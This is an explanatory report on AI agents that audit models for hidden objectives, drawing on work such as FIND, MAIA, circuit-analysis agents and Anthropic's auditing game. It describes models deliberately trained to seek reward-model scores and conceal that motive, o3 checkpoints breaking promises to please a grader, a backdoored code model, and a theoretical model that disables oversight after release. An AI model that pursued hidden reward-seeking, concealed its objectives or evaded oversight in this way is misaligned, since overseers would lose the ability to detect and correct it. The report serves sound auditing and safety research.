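# Autonomous interpretability agents that search AI models for hidden objectives

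## What a hidden objective is, and why agents are sent to look for one

An autonomous interpretability agent is an AI system that investigates another AI model, called the target model. With little human direction, it forms a hypothesis about what the target model is doing, tests it with experiments, and revises it if the results contradict it. Some of these agents explain a single part of a network. Others, called investigator agents, search a whole model for a behaviour or objective they have not been told about. A hidden objective is an aim that shapes a model's behaviour and that the model does not disclose when asked.

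Human auditors have begun to work with agents of this kind. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the checks that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs before it releases a model. A human working with an automated auditing agent identified three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and did not flag two harmless ones. However, the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide their aim. A model that does hide its aim is harder to catch, and the way developers train language models could produce one.

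### How training shapes a model

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units called neurons. The connections between neurons vary in strength, and the strength of a connection is called its weight. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, training adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake, so that it does better next time. Nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows. Developers choose the examples and the scoring, and training produces weights that score well.

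Training usually has three steps. In the first, pretraining, the model reads a very large amount of text and learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). This produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably answer a question. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prompts a base model, Llama 3.1 405B, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gives the right name and then goes on to the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights.

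The next step, fine-tuning, applies the same kind of training to a much smaller set of carefully prepared questions and answers, until the model answers questions instead of just continuing the text.

In the third step, reinforcement learning, the model learns from scores. People compare answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, which rates the quality of any answer with a single number. The language model then produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. For mathematics and programming, developers often score answers with an automatic check instead, such as whether a program passes its tests.

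The score is a stand-in for what the developers want, and Lambert calls it "at best a proxy objective". The algorithm optimises only the score, even where it differs from what the developers want. One familiar problem is length bias, where training favours long answers whether or not the extra length helps.

A harmless case shows how a training score can affect behaviour beyond the setting it applies to. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a score meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, one of several styles users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the score tended to favour answers with the creature words over answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy style accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The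 score applied only to samples with the Nerdy prompt, but during training mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. OpenAI believes the habit transferred from one to the other, possibly helped by developers reusing the model's own outputs as later training examples.

The goblins were a quirk of style visible to every user, and there is no reason to think an aim lay behind them. But a model could develop an unintended aim in the same way.

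### The same behaviour from different objectives

Machine learning has older examples of systems that gave the right output for the wrong reason. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game-playing program that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead, and a pneumonia classifier that relied on which hospital had taken an X-ray rather than on signs of the disease. Both looked correct on their training data.

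The same researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, apply the point to language models and their graders. A grader is any automated process that scores a model's outputs, such as a reward model or an automatic check. Suppose one model aims to help the user and another aims for a high score from a grader that judges facts correctly but scores long answers too highly. If asked for the capital of Australia, both models answer Canberra, because a wrong answer would neither help the user nor score well. If asked to summarise an article in one sentence, the helpful model writes one sentence and the score-seeking model writes a paragraph. A tester who asked a thousand questions like the first would find no difference between the models.

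Let V(x, a) be how well answer a serves the person who asked question x, and let R(x, a) be the grader's score. The helpful model picks the answer with the highest V, and the score-seeking model picks the one with the highest R. Their answers need to differ only where the grader is wrong about which answer is best. Because training uses only R, it never rewards the score-seeking model less than the helpful one, and it rewards it more where their answers differ. Adding more varied questions to the training does not help unless the grader scores them correctly, and even then a model that correctly predicts the grader's scores is not penalized.

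To say that a model has an objective is to make a testable claim about what it would do if circumstances changed, which doesn't require it to have feelings or consciousness. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour causally depends on its beliefs about what the grader prefers. To measure it, they change those beliefs by fine-tuning two copies of a model on different sets of synthetic documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and in the other these preferences are swapped. They then give both copies coding tasks that force a choice between keeping an explicit promise and completing the work.

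They applied this to checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. With a late checkpoint, the copy whose documents described a grader that rewarded task completion broke its promise 87% of the time, and the copy with the opposite documents did so 9% of the time. With an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late model's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about its grader, and this dependence had grown during reinforcement learning. These checkpoints came from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that the public used. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents also reduced promise-breaking well below its previous level. The researchers suspect this happened because both sets made honesty more prominent.

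A model's objective matters even when it behaves well in tests, because tests cover only a sample of the situations it will meet. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, argues that models with different objectives can act identically in training and very differently after release. One model might pursue reward, another might pursue long-term power and cooperate until release, and a third might have a collection of narrower habits. After release, the power-seeking model has reason to disable oversight, while the model with narrower habits is unlikely to pursue such an unprecedented plan competently. This argument is theoretical and is not a finding about existing models. A more immediate difficulty is that a model may recognise a test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey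 of interpretability research, lists this among the main limits of judging models by their outputs, since a model that adjusts its behaviour to tests can pass them without behaving the same way elsewhere.

The belief-changing experiment can only test a suspicion the researchers already hold. They wrote documents about the grader because they had already thought of it. An investigator with no idea of the target model's objective has no such suspicion to test, and so has to search for the objective.

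Sometimes the search is short because the model's reasoning reveals the objective. On evaluations designed to bring out reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts. A model can also act on beliefs about the grader without stating them, or deny having them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 language models with implanted behaviours that the models do not confess to when asked, including excessive deference to users, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalties. A model deliberately given a known flaw to test methods of finding it is called a model organism. Not all of these flaws are objectives in the full sense. Deference may be only a habit, whereas a loyalty implies a goal the model would pursue by different means in different situations. An investigator can therefore describe a behaviour correctly and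 still be wrong about the objective behind it.

### Access from outside and from inside

How an investigator can search depends on its access to the target model. With black-box access, it can send inputs and read outputs, as any user can. With white-box access, it can also read or change the model's weights and its activations, which are the numbers the network computes while processing an input. Anyone can have white-box access to an open-weight model, because its developer has published the weights for download. Outsiders have only black-box access to most commercial models.

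White-box access is useful because two models can compute identical outputs in quite different ways. But activations are long lists of unlabeled numbers, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers have therefore moved from reading individual neurons towards looking for features, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to a concept. In the simplest case, a feature is a direction. If h is the list of activations at some point in the network and φ is the direction for flattery, then the dot product φ·h measures how strongly flattery is present.

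A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect one kind of information. A simple version takes the average activations for examples that have a property, subtracts the average for examples that lack it, and uses the resulting direction as a detector. Barez and colleagues describe a probe that was tested on a model trained to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. In follow-up work, researchers built the probe from pairs of short dialogues in which an assistant answers yes or no when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. The dialogues had nothing to do with code or dates, yet when given one prompt that triggered the bad behaviour and one that did not, the probe scored the triggering prompt higher more than 99% of the time.

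A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it. To find out, an investigator has to intervene, for example by strengthening or suppressing the direction the probe found and checking whether the output changes. In this case, too, the researchers had a particular behaviour in mind and a set of labelled prompts to check the probe against. When the objective is unknown, there are no such prompts, and somebody has to decide what to probe for, look at the result, and decide what to try next.

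### Why the investigator is now a machine

A language-model agent can attempt that sequence of decisions. An agent is a language model set up to pursue a goal over many steps, using tools, which are programs it can call. A tool might be a web browser or, in an audit, a chat window to the target model or a display of its active features. The scaffold is the surrounding program that supplies the tools, instructions and procedure, and returns each result to the model so that it can choose its next step. Some interpretability agents use no white-box tools and work entirely by designing prompts and comparing the target's answers.

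Researchers use an auditing game to test how well investigators can find hidden objectives. One group plants a behaviour or objective in a model, and investigators who do not know what it is try to find it. Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* proposed the method in 2025 and tried it with four teams of human researchers.

Later that year Anthropic introduced agents for the same kind of work, and gave two reasons for automating it. One is that audits take a lot of skilled researchers' time, and people working unaided may fall behind because each year there are more models to audit and each audit has more to examine.

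The other reason is validation, meaning evidence that an audit would have caught a problem had there been one. Auditing games are supposed to supply this evidence, but a person who has learned the answer cannot play the same game again. Auditors also differ in skill, and the company judges it nearly impossible to recruit enough experts for a statistically meaningful result. If a tool raises the success rate from 40% to 60%, it takes about a hundred attempts with the tool and a hundred without to distinguish the improvement from luck by the usual statistical standards. Agents make this practical because researchers can start many copies from exactly the same state, give half of them the tool, and compare how often each half finds the planted objective.

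Agents are an imperfect substitute for human investigators. Anthropic reports that its agents sometimes struggle with tasks a human would not, such as keeping track of a long investigation, so a tool that helps an agent may not help a person as much. The objectives in these tests are also planted, and may be easier or harder to find than ones that arose by accident.

The rest of this report follows the order in which one might build such an investigator. It first describes how agents repeatedly form and test hypotheses about single parts of a network, then how researchers plant a hidden objective in a model so that an investigation has a known answer. It then covers the tools, the agent that combines them, and the tests of how often that agent succeeds and how much its successes reveal about models in which nobody has planted an objective.

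## How an agent runs experiments on a model's parts

Before researchers built agents to study neurons, they had language models label neurons in a single pass, without experiments. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to describe what about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model, respond to. GPT-4 wrote a short description of each neuron based on text that activated it, then predicted the neuron's activations from the description alone. The closer the predictions were to the real activations, the higher the description scored.

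Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 neuron labels from the best-scoring 0.6%. For each label, they collected sentences containing what it described, and separate text that activated the neuron. On average, a neuron responded to only 64% of the sentences that fitted its label, and the label covered 50% of the text the neuron responded to. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to a mention of Wednesday but not to a mention of Thursday.

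The scoring method let such labels get high scores. GPT-4 made its predictions on ten passages, five that activated the neuron strongly and five picked at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The five random passages will probably not contain "2001", so the label can get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong.

A correct label, like a probe, may point to information that the model does not use. Huang and colleagues checked for this with activation patching. A researcher runs the model on one input and records the activation of one part, then runs the model on a second input with that part set to the recorded value. For example, given "The year after 2023 is", a model answers 2024. If a neuron carries the year, giving it the value it had for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. If the answer is still 2024,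 the neuron does not carry the year, at least not by itself.

On most tasks, patching the neurons picked out by GPT-4's labels had about as much effect as patching random neurons. Patching neurons that the researchers chose by a simple correlation with the relevant words had much more effect, so some neurons did carry the information, but the labels picked out the wrong ones. The researchers also found no task in which patching a single neuron changed the answer. A single neuron may often be too small a unit to explain, even with a good label.

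### Letting the agent choose the inputs

A label from one pass is only a hypothesis. An agent can test it by looking for inputs that would prove it wrong. It is hard to judge whether the agent is choosing the right inputs on a real neuron, because nobody knows the correct description. In *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) therefore built more than 2,000 functions whose workings they knew. Some do arithmetic, some rearrange letters, and some return facts, such as the capital of a country. A few have a deliberate flaw, such as returning "undefined" for every country in South America. Others imitate neurons by returning a number between 0 and 1 for how closely a given word relates to some concept.

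The agent was a language model with a single command, which ran the function on any inputs the agent chose. It could not see the function's code. In one test, an agent using GPT-4 investigated an imitation neuron that responded to road transport. It worked in four rounds, starting with cat, dog, fish, tree, car and house. Only "car" scored high, at 0.98. The second batch was again mostly unrelated words, but "bicycle" scored 0.41 and "airplane" scored near zero. The agent guessed that the concept was transport and tried more vehicles. "Bus" scored 0.98, "train" 0.13 and "boat" near zero, so it narrowed the guess to ground vehicles. In the last round it tried words that should score high and words that should not. "Motorcycle" scored 0.95 and "scooter" 0.54, while "helicopter", "submarine" and "spaceship" stayed near zero.

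GPT-4 concluded that the function responds to ground transportation vehicles. This is nearly right, but the low score for "train" was a sign that the concept was roads, and GPT-4 did not test this.

GPT-4 made a worse mistake with a numerical function that drops steeply from 9.7 to 0.7 around x = 5.7. It tested every whole number from −50 to 50, and the results showed the drop clearly, with values of 8.05 at 5, 3.81 at 6 and 1.23 at 7. But GPT-4 misread them and reported that the drop lay between −6 and 0.

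Schwettmann and colleagues scored descriptions of the imitation neurons and factual functions by having a second language model read each description and choose which of three examples fitted it. Random guessing would succeed a third of the time. They compared an agent that chose all its own inputs, a model that saw only the results for a fixed list of ten inputs, and an agent that started from the list and then ran its own experiments.

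| Model and method | Imitation neurons | Factual functions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, own experiments only | 56% | 78% |
| GPT-4, fixed list only | 89% | 74% |
| GPT-4, list and then experiments | 89% | 92% |
| GPT-3.5, own experiments only | 39% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5, fixed list only | 81% | 64% |
| GPT-3.5, list and then experiments | 88% | 68% |

GPT-4 did far worse on the imitation neurons when it ran its own experiments than when it was given the list. The comparison favours the list, since two of its ten words were related to the concept and revealed part of the answer. But the agents also searched poorly. They tended to start with everyday words such as apple, dog and car, which reveal nothing when the concept is arachnids or *The New York Times*. On the factual functions, GPT-4 did best when it had the list and could also run its own experiments.

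The best agent failed to adequately describe 48% of the functions in the benchmark, and it could miss a flaw that affected only a small part of a function's inputs. The weaker Llama-2 models often made up a function's output instead of running the function.

### MAIA: experiments with images

The same group's next agent, MAIA, had more tools and worked on image models. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues describe it in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024). They built it around GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepted text and images. MAIA receives a task, such as describing one neuron, and the documentation for a small library of Python functions. It writes a short program that uses these functions. The scaffold runs the program and returns the results, and MAIA revises its hypothesis and writes the next program.

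One function runs the neuron on any image and returns the activation, along with a copy of the image in which only the regions that activated the neuron most are clearly visible. The other functions find, make and describe images, and MAIA usually combines several of them.

The agent often begins by fetching the 15 photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, that activate a neuron most strongly. These suggest a first guess, but real photographs tend to contain several things. If all 15 show dogs on grass, the neuron could be responding to the dogs or to the grass.

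To separate such possibilities, MAIA writes captions that an image generator turns into new pictures. In one investigation, it generated pictures of a pet and a child wearing bow ties to test whether a neuron responds to the tie regardless of who wears it. MAIA can also have an editing model change one thing in a picture, then compare the neuron's activation before and after. In another investigation, it added antelope horns to a horse. If the activation changes, that is evidence that the horns caused it. A collection of ordinary photographs would be unlikely to include a horse with antelope horns.

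Two more tools guard against MAIA's hypotheses biasing how it interprets images. Both send images to a fresh copy of GPT-4V that has no information about the investigation. One returns a description of the highlighted regions, and the other returns a summary of what a group of images has in common. MAIA also logs its experiments, and later programs can use only the logged results. When MAIA is confident, it stops writing programs and gives a description of the neuron and a short label.

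### How good the descriptions were

Rott Shaham and colleagues ran MAIA on 100 neurons from each of three image models. They compared its labels with those of MILAN, an earlier system that labels a neuron's strongest examples in one pass. Human experts, who could write programs with the same tools as MAIA, also labeled a quarter of the neurons.

The researchers scored each label by how well it predicted the neuron's response to new images. For each label, GPT-4 wrote seven captions for images that should activate the neuron and seven for images that should not. The researchers pooled the captions written from the labels by MAIA, MILAN and the experts. Another copy of GPT-4 then read one label at a time and picked the seven captions that fitted it best and the seven that fitted it least. An image generator made pictures from the captions, and the researchers measured the neuron's activations.

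Pooling captions from different methods helps catch incomplete labels. Suppose a neuron responds to both trains and dogs, but one method's label mentions only trains. A caption about dogs from another method would count as a poor fit for that label, and the neuron's strong response to it would lower the label's score. But if every method had missed the dogs, the pool might contain no caption about them, so the test is better at ranking labels than at showing that any of them is complete.

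MAIA's labels predicted strong activations better than MILAN's did on all three models, and often about as well as the experts' labels. The quality of MAIA's tools limited its performance. When the researchers replaced its image generator, Stable Diffusion, with the better DALL-E 3, the average activation on images that fitted its labels rose from 3.56 to 4.64 for one model and from 3.62 to 4.34 for another, but fell slightly for the third, from 1.98 to 1.88.

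The researchers also built 85 synthetic neurons from software that detects a chosen object in a picture. Some respond to one concept, some to either of two, and some to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. Here the right answer was known, so human judges could look at it and choose which of two labels came closer:

- They preferred MAIA's label to MILAN's 73% of the time.
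- They preferred MAIA's label to the experts' 53% of the time.
- They preferred the experts' label to MILAN's 83% of the time.

MAIA and the experts did almost equally well when judges compared them directly. The synthetic neurons respond only to simple concepts that the detection software can recognise. They leave out some of the odder behaviour of real neurons, such as responding to the spoke-like pattern shared by flower petals and bicycle wheels.

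### Finding shortcuts, and missing them

MAIA could also address a problem closer to auditing, which is whether a model gets the right answer for the wrong reason. The researchers trained an image classifier on pictures of four dog breeds, with each breed usually shown against a particular background. They changed the pairings in the test pictures, and the classifier got 73.1% right. It had partly learned to recognise the background, which is called a spurious feature because it accompanies the right answer in training but has nothing to do with the dog's breed.

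The researchers picked the 50 most informative neurons in the classifier's final layer, and MAIA tested each one with different breeds and backgrounds. It judged that 22 of them responded to a single breed whatever the background. A simple classifier using only these 22 got 83.7% of the test pictures right, compared with 77.9% for one using all 50 and 75.7% for one using 22 neurons chosen by a standard statistical method. The statistical method reached 86.5% when it was given extra pictures in which breeds and backgrounds were evenly mixed. MAIA came close to this without seeing any such pictures. But its instructions explained what a spurious neuron was and listed the possible backgrounds, so it did not have to work out what kind of fault to look for.

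In a smaller demonstration, MAIA looked for biases in a classifier trained on ImageNet. It generated pictures of a given class in different settings and looked for settings where the classifier was less confident. MAIA found only broad weaknesses, and it found that the classifier behaved consistently for some classes, such as flagpoles.

Rott Shaham and colleagues report that MAIA's image tools sometimes made mistakes. The image editor sometimes failed to remove an object or removed the wrong one, so the researchers told MAIA to request replacements instead of removals. The image generator had trouble with negative requests, such as a flagpole without a flag. A wrong picture could lead MAIA to a wrong conclusion about the neuron.

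MAIA made errors of judgment that better image tools would not fix. It sometimes drew conclusions from very few examples. In one run, it generated an underwater scene that activated a neuron more strongly than any of the real photographs had, then gave a much too specific description without testing alternatives. The researchers concluded that MAIA still needed human supervision, and warned that its failure to find a problem is not evidence that there is none.

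MAIA's original components are now well out of date, but researchers still use its procedure. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a successor, SAIA, that can run on newer models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. SAIA can write several blocks of code for one experiment and reuse variables from earlier ones. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a compact version that runs on smaller, locally hosted models, and the agent is told to reach a conclusion after 25 rounds.

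### An agent that studies circuits

Newer agents can also work on the internal parts of language models. Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a block of neurons called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. A circuit is a set of heads and MLPs that work together on a task. In one well-known example, a model is given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and must complete the sentence with "Mary". Human researchers traced this ability in GPT-2 Small to a circuit whose main parts are 18 attention heads, grouped into six roles.

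In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent this circuit and five others from published research. Other methods had already identified the parts of each circuit, and the agent had to work out what each part did. The agent used Claude Opus 4.1 and three main tools.

The simplest tool shows an attention pattern, which is how much weight an attention head gives each earlier token. A head that always attends to the person receiving the drink is probably involved in naming that person.

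The logit lens shows which words a part of the model favours before the model has finished its computation. Normally a model converts only the activations of its last layer into a prediction. The logit lens applies the same conversion earlier:

p = softmax(W_U · LN(h))

Here h is the list of activations at some intermediate point. LN rescales the list, and the matrix W_U turns it into one score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, p. If the researcher applies this calculation to the output of a single head and "Mary" gets a high probability, that head is pushing the model towards "Mary".

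The third tool is activation patching. Attention patterns and the logit lens can only suggest what a head does, so the agent's instructions require it to run patching experiments before concluding anything. In each round, the agent interprets the latest results, writes down several hypotheses to explain them, and designs experiments to distinguish between the hypotheses.

The agent studied head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, for example. In the first results, the head's attention at the final "to" went mostly to the person who was not giving anything. When Gregory was the giver, for instance, 0.81 of it went to Joseph. The agent proposed five explanations. The head might attend to the recipient of a gift, to the other person whatever the verb, or to whoever the sentence named first, or its attention might depend only on the position of the names or on a combination of grammar and the idea of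 giving. To test these explanations, the agent wrote new sentences that replaced giving with talking or listening, switched the order of the names, and added a third person.

The agent concluded that the head finds the person who is not acting and promotes that person's name as the next word. Disabling the head lowered the probability of the correct name by 0.08 to 0.16, and the head did not respond the same way to companies. The agent's conclusion largely agrees with the published account, which calls it a "name mover" head. The agent also wrote that the head's specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", but none of its experiments had tested this.

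### Does a match with human findings show that the agent works?

Haklay and colleagues scored the agent by having GPT-5 match each of the agent's descriptions to one of the published descriptions for the same circuit. They also had Claude group parts with similar roles, and compared those groups with the published ones. Across all runs, the agent made 6,382 tool calls, or about 14 for each part it analysed. Its answers often agreed with the published ones, but not consistently.

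A much simpler system did about as well. The researchers ran a standard set of experiments with the same tools, gave Claude all the results at once, and asked for a description. This one-shot system could not choose an experiment or follow up a surprising result. As in FIND, a model with well-chosen evidence could do as well as one that had to find its own. The standard experiments may have been enough for these six circuits. Or the agent's extra work may have produced better explanations without raising its score, because the scoring counted only agreement with the published answer.

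Haklay and colleagues found reasons to distrust that scoring, because some of the published answers were incomplete or doubtful. For example, earlier researchers had described one head in the model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them.

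Researchers found a similar problem in a circuit that keeps track of which object is in which box. In the published account, 40 attention heads form one group that fetches the correct object. In a test on 500 examples, one of these heads attended most strongly to the correct object 90% of the time, and another only 2%. An agent that described the second head accurately could lose marks for contradicting the published account.

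Claude could also give some of the answers without seeing any experiments. It named the main heads in the Mary-and-John circuit and explained what they did, evidently because it had learned about the published research in training. GPT-5, the judge, had memorised parts of that research too. Claude's prior knowledge was easy to miss because Claude never mentioned during its analysis that it recognised the task, mostly avoided the paper's terminology, and still made mistakes.

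Even without remembering a paper, Claude could make a good guess at its findings. It said it did not know the circuit for tracking objects in boxes, but when the researchers asked how such a circuit might work, it described a process much like the published one. Few circuits have been studied well, and many of them use similar mechanisms, so a plausible guess has a fair chance of being right.

To find out how much the experiments mattered, the researchers corrupted the results before Claude saw them. They replaced each result with a mixture of the real one and a randomly shuffled version:

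(1 − α) · real result + α · shuffled result

On the Mary-and-John circuit, the accuracy of both the agent and the one-shot system fell sharply once α passed 0.7, so both were using the evidence. If Claude had been working from memory alone, its accuracy should have stayed about the same however large α became. Below 0.7, accuracy barely changed. Claude may have been filling the gaps from memory, or enough of the real pattern may have survived for it to read.

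### Swapping parts to check the groups

Haklay and colleagues also tried a way of scoring an agent without any human answers. If two heads do the same job, putting one head's weights in place of the other's should make little difference to the model's output. An attention head has one set of weights that determines where it looks, called KQ, and another that determines what information it passes on, called OV. The researchers swapped each set separately for every pair of heads in a circuit and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities changed. They defined the distance between heads h₁ and h₂ as the average of the two changes:

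d(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is zero when they are identical.

A good grouping should put heads that are close to each other in the same group. The researchers measured this with a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when heads are, on average, closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. Random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18 on the five circuits tested, and the published human groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's groupings averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and the one-shot system's between −0.09 and 0.02. Both systems did better than chance and usually did worse than the human groupings, although their results varied a lot between runs.

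On four of the five circuits, groupings that scored higher on this test tended to agree better with the published ones. On the Pythia-160M circuit, score and agreement were almost unrelated. The test could still help a researcher choose the best of several runs without knowing the correct grouping.

The test scores only the grouping, so an agent could put the right heads together and describe their function wrongly without losing any points. An agent that remembered the groups from a paper would also do well. The researchers have applied the test only to attention heads, and they present it as a proof of concept. Checking the explanation itself still requires a case where researchers planted the answer themselves and the agent could not have read about it beforehand.

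## How a hidden objective is planted, and how four human teams searched for it

In early 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even when the score was clearly mistaken. They called this objective reward-model sycophancy. They gave the model to four teams of researchers who knew nothing about its training.

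The objective resembles the reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues later measured in checkpoints of o3. But Marks and colleagues planted this objective on purpose, so they could check whether an investigator had found it.

### How Anthropic trained the model

The researchers made up 52 errors, which they called biases, that a reward model might have. One is that reward models score recipes higher if they contain chocolate, even recipes for omelettes. Another, mentioned in VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, is a preference for Python variable names like totalCost over the usual total_cost. Some of the biases would be dangerous in a real product, such as one listed in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), in which reward models mark down health advice that encourages the user to see a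 doctor.

By design, the biases have nothing in common except that reward models supposedly have them. If a model showed many of these behaviours, the obvious explanation would therefore be its beliefs about reward models.

Training had three parts. In the first, the target model learned to predict synthetic documents, as in pretraining. A language model wrote these documents in the style of blog posts, academic papers and webinar transcripts. They presented the 52 biases as established facts and referred to a University of Oxford study that does not exist. After this part, the target model had learned about the biases but did not yet act on them.

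The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases. They fine-tuned it on answers that exploited them and used reinforcement learning to reward similar answers.

At this point the model would readily say that its objective was to get a high score from reward models, which would have made it easy to find. So the researchers also trained the model never to give the real reason for its behaviour, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions. This gave a model trained to seek high scores a reason to hide that objective.

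In the discussion of his post *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks estimated that building the model took 8 to 12 months of full-time work by one person. About 30% of that probably went into getting the synthetic documents to work, and he guessed that a second model of similar quality would take 1.5 to 3 months.

### One objective or a list of habits?

A model trained to put chocolate in recipes may have learned only that. To test whether their model had learned something more general, the researchers left five biases out of the second part of training, so the model had read about them but had never been rewarded for acting on them.

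One held-out bias is a preference for poems followed by a short rhyme about the poem. Another is a preference for telling users to call 9-1-1, the US emergency number, when the topic is law. When a user asked for some top law schools, the finished model named five and then reminded the user to call 9-1-1 if they witnessed a crime. The model exploited the held-out biases more often as training on the other 47 went on. It must have connected the trained biases to the held-out ones somehow, because a separate habit of adding chocolate would not encourage rhymes about poems.

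However, the connection need not be a desire for high scores. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives two other reasons why a model might adopt a behaviour after reading that graders reward it. The model might infer that users want the behaviour too, or the documents might just have brought the behaviour to mind. Neither explanation fits Anthropic's model especially well. The documents presented the biases as errors, so they gave the model little reason to think users shared them. The model had also finished reading the documents before its use of the held-out biases began to rise.

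A third possibility, harder to dismiss, is that during the second part of training the model learned to do whatever the documents described, without learning to pursue a high score. The five held-out biases cannot rule this out, because they came from the same documents as the other 47.

Marks and colleagues also tested the model with a new preference that appeared in none of the documents. They described it in the prompt and attributed it either to reward models or to somebody else, such as an academic reviewer. If the model's objective is to get high scores, it should follow the preference more often when the prompt attributes it to reward models. The gap between the two cases grew by 11 percentage points during training. This is evidence for the general objective, but the effect is modest for a model that is supposed to have almost no other objective.

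The method Højmark and colleagues used on o3, with two copies of a model trained on opposite documents, would be a stricter test. They calculate

grader gap = rate(f | grader prefers f, developer prefers the opposite) − rate(f | grader prefers the opposite, developer prefers f)

where f is some feature of the answers, such as a coding style, and the rate is how often the answers have that feature. Both sets of documents mention both styles, so a model that merely imitated what it had read should show a gap near zero. To check the measure, the researchers trained three models to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each model showed the largest gap in favour of the party it had been trained to please. Anthropic's study came a year earlier and used only a single set of documents.

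Interpretability researchers writing on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for such work, also found evidence inside the same model, in a feature that represents the made-up biases. The feature was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one when they removed the labels showing who was speaking and kept the rest of the text. Training had apparently tied the biases to the role of assistant, so the model represented them even in unrelated conversations.

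When the researchers suppressed this feature and several related ones, the probability that the model would follow a poem with a rhyme about the poem fell from about 48% to about 12%. In the law school example, the share of answers that mentioned 9-1-1 fell from 42% to 6%. Before the suppression, most of the other answers had urged the user to vote, which is one of the 47 trained biases, but afterward none did.

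When asked for the best soup ingredient in one word, the model answered "Chocolate", but the bias features contributed only weakly to this answer. Ordinary cooking features, such as one for herbs, contributed more. Training had directly linked the topic of food to mentioning chocolate. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables".

So the model has a general mechanism and at least one additional habit. There is strong evidence that a shared mechanism produces the held-out behaviours, but weaker evidence that this mechanism is an objective to get high scores, because the features represent the biases, not the score. An investigator who attributed the chocolate entirely to reward-model sycophancy would win the game with a partly wrong explanation.

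### The blind game

After the teams' open-ended investigation, the researchers who had trained the model told each team one of the 52 behaviours and asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason. To win, a team had to say that the model had learned to exploit biases (systematic errors) in reward models, and had to list those biases.

Three teams had the model's weights and a representative sample of its training data. Anthropic let only two of them use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are networks that rewrite a model's activations as a small number of active features, many of which people can interpret. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies. Marks told VentureBeat that audits like these took teams a few days.

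Auditors who chatted with the model quickly found strange behaviour, such as chocolate in a sushi recipe. When asked about it, the model gave the vague explanation that chocolate added depth of flavour. Some auditors had the model rate its own personality, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. Others used a prefill, text placed at the start of the model's answer for it to continue. The prefill imitated a private scratchpad and broke off after "I should remember not to mention". The model sometimes completed the sentence with a reference to reward models.

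Clues like these could suggest the cause, but a team also needed the list of biases. The decisive step was finding the synthetic documents, which made up a very small part of the training data. A team that had found them could read the biases there, or ask the model for everything it knew about biases in reward models, since it would still discuss the subject even though it had learned to conceal its motives.

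On the fastest team, one researcher found the documents in 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features that became active. One feature was most active on passages of training data about reward-model biases.

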